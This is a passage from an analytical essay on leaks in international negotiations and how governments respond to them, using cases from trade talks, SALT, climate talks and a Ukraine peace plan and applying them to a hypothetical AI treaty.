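How far the argument holds depends on three conditions: the terms must be bad for a party with a fair claim to a say, that party must have the power to object, and the drafters must still be able to change the text. Ukraine's case met all three. The developing countries that read the Danish text in 2009 had the power to object, but the conference had already started and there was hardly any time left to repair the draft.

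Leakers choose to disclose what helps their side. If Castle and Pelc are right that most leaks are defensive, the public will mostly see the clauses that someone wants removed, and seldom those gained in return. Readers of a leaked cap on American developers, for instance, might never see the inspections agreed in exchange for it.

The source may also have aims unrelated to the treaty. Before Britain's general election in December 2019, unredacted papers from British-American trade talks appeared online. The opposition Labour Party used them to argue that the government was putting the health service up for sale. In *UK Trade Leaks*, a report for the research company Graphika, Nimmo (2019) found that people hiding their identities had spread the papers in much the same way as a known Russian influence operation. The documents were genuine, so voters learned something true, but a British official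 who blamed his American counterparts for the leak would have been wrong to distrust them.

### Choosing a response

Governments usually start by saying nothing. Canada did so in 2014 without obvious harm, since an official text was only weeks away. Silence does more harm when a government would be expected to defend itself. In the earlier example, a leak cut trust from 0.4 to 0.21. With 1,000 rivals instead of 100, 80 honest states and 300 cheats would have suffered that leak. If 70 percent of the honest states would publish the whole file to clear their names, but only 20 percent of the cheats would dare to, then 56 honest states and 60 cheats publish, and trust in a state that publishes rises to 0.48. The other 24 honest states and 240 cheats stay silent, and trust in a silent state falls to 0.09.

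The calculation changes if the confidentiality rules forbid publication. Honest and dishonest governments would both stay silent, so trust would stay at 0.21. NFTC's *The Art of the Leak*, a complaint by an American business lobby, points out that critics can attack a leaked document knowing that officials cannot answer fully without breaking their own rules. The lobby wanted the trade deals to pass, but its description is accurate. Two governments drafting an AI treaty could therefore agree beforehand that if a substantial part of an article leaks, either may publish the rest after giving the other, say, 48 hours' notice.

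Denial works best when it is narrow and other people can check it. Egypt denied only that it supported a particular draft, and the other sponsors could have contradicted that denial. In 2009 the Danish government replied that its text was only a working paper, which was defensible but did not address the complaint about who had been consulted. Rubio's correction may have been true, but it came after senators from both parties had told reporters something else, and it left Ukraine's supporters unsure whom to blame. A government should agree internally on its account of a document before any official comments on it.

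Publishing the full text helps when a leak has given a misleading impression of it. It does not help when the text is as bad as people fear, and officials tend to treat that as a problem of presentation. Stavinoha used freedom-of-information requests to read the European Commission's internal papers on the US-EU trade talks. While the Commission publicly promised openness and dialogue, its officials were preoccupied with monitoring and containing the campaign against the deal. The EU's published proposals protected it when the 2016 leak came, but they did not win over people who disliked what was in them. Publishing only some documents can be worse than publishing all or none, as the ITU found when it published one and left readers to assume that the others contained something worse.

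Trying to identify the leaker has worked least well in these cases. The lie-detector tests of 1971 frightened officials but did not find the culprit. Six weeks after Nixon called for them, men working for the same unit broke into the office of a psychiatrist whose patient, Daniel Ellsberg, had leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War. The break-in was one of the abuses that ended Nixon's presidency. The SALT leak had helped convince the unit that leaks threatened national security enough to justify extreme measures, though it did not cause the break-in.

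Technical methods of tracing a source are cheaper but easier to evade. Alemanno explains that Greenpeace did not release the original US-EU documents because deliberate typing errors or odd formatting might have identified whose copies they were. Many investigations may not be serious. Patz (2017), in *Bureaucratic politics and the prevention of leaks in the European Commission*, argues that leaking is a normal part of how officials compete, so leak prevention is only really meant to work in a few important cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leaks* summarises a similar argument that powerful officials in Washington benefit from a permissive culture and so rarely enforce the laws against leaking.

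If that is right, a government that demands its partner punish a leaker may be asking for something the partner does not do even for itself, so a refusal would be weak evidence of bad faith.

Narrowing the group reduces the number of possible leakers and may also make members who fear leaks more candid. Fehrler and Hahn studied committees whose members might pass information to outsiders. In their theory, a committee under threat of leaks approves projects as often as one that meets in the open, and does no better for the people it serves. It also tends to recommend rejecting a project whenever its members have shared precise information with one another. Committees need not bargain with a rival, but negotiators who expect leaks will probably also hold back, which leaves them with the drawbacks of both closed and open talks.

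Negotiators can respond to a leak by restricting access to the draft, but a treaty eventually needs more people. Nixon and Kissinger kept the SALT bargain of May 1971 within a tiny circle, and nothing leaked before they announced it. They then had to give the details to government departments, and two months later the American position was in the newspaper. People who lose access after a leak also know that someone suspects them, and most of them will be innocent.

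Briefing states outside the talks addresses the kind of leak that damages trust most, in which those states discover a deal made without them. Speaking at the Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program, Mikhail Troitskiy advised mediators to brief allies, legislators and community leaders in confidence so that the final terms do not surprise them. He warned that a mediator who only keeps asking for trust is the first to lose credibility, particularly if one side is using the secrecy to stall.

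Each extra briefing adds someone who could leak the terms, but it also makes a leak less harmful. Suppose two drafters would lose 10 points of cooperation if an affected ally first read the terms in the press, and 3 if the ally already knew them. Without a briefing, the chance of a leak is 20 percent and the expected loss is 2 points. With one, the chance rises to 40 percent, but the expected loss falls to 1.2. The drafters should brief the ally unless a briefing would more than triple the chance of a leak.

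The briefing also has to come before the leak. European governments joined the work on the Ukraine plan within four days of the first reports, but by then Russia had already praised the text they were arguing against. If Washington had shown them the limit on Ukraine's forces a week earlier, it would have heard the same objection in private and could have changed the number without losing a Russian endorsement.
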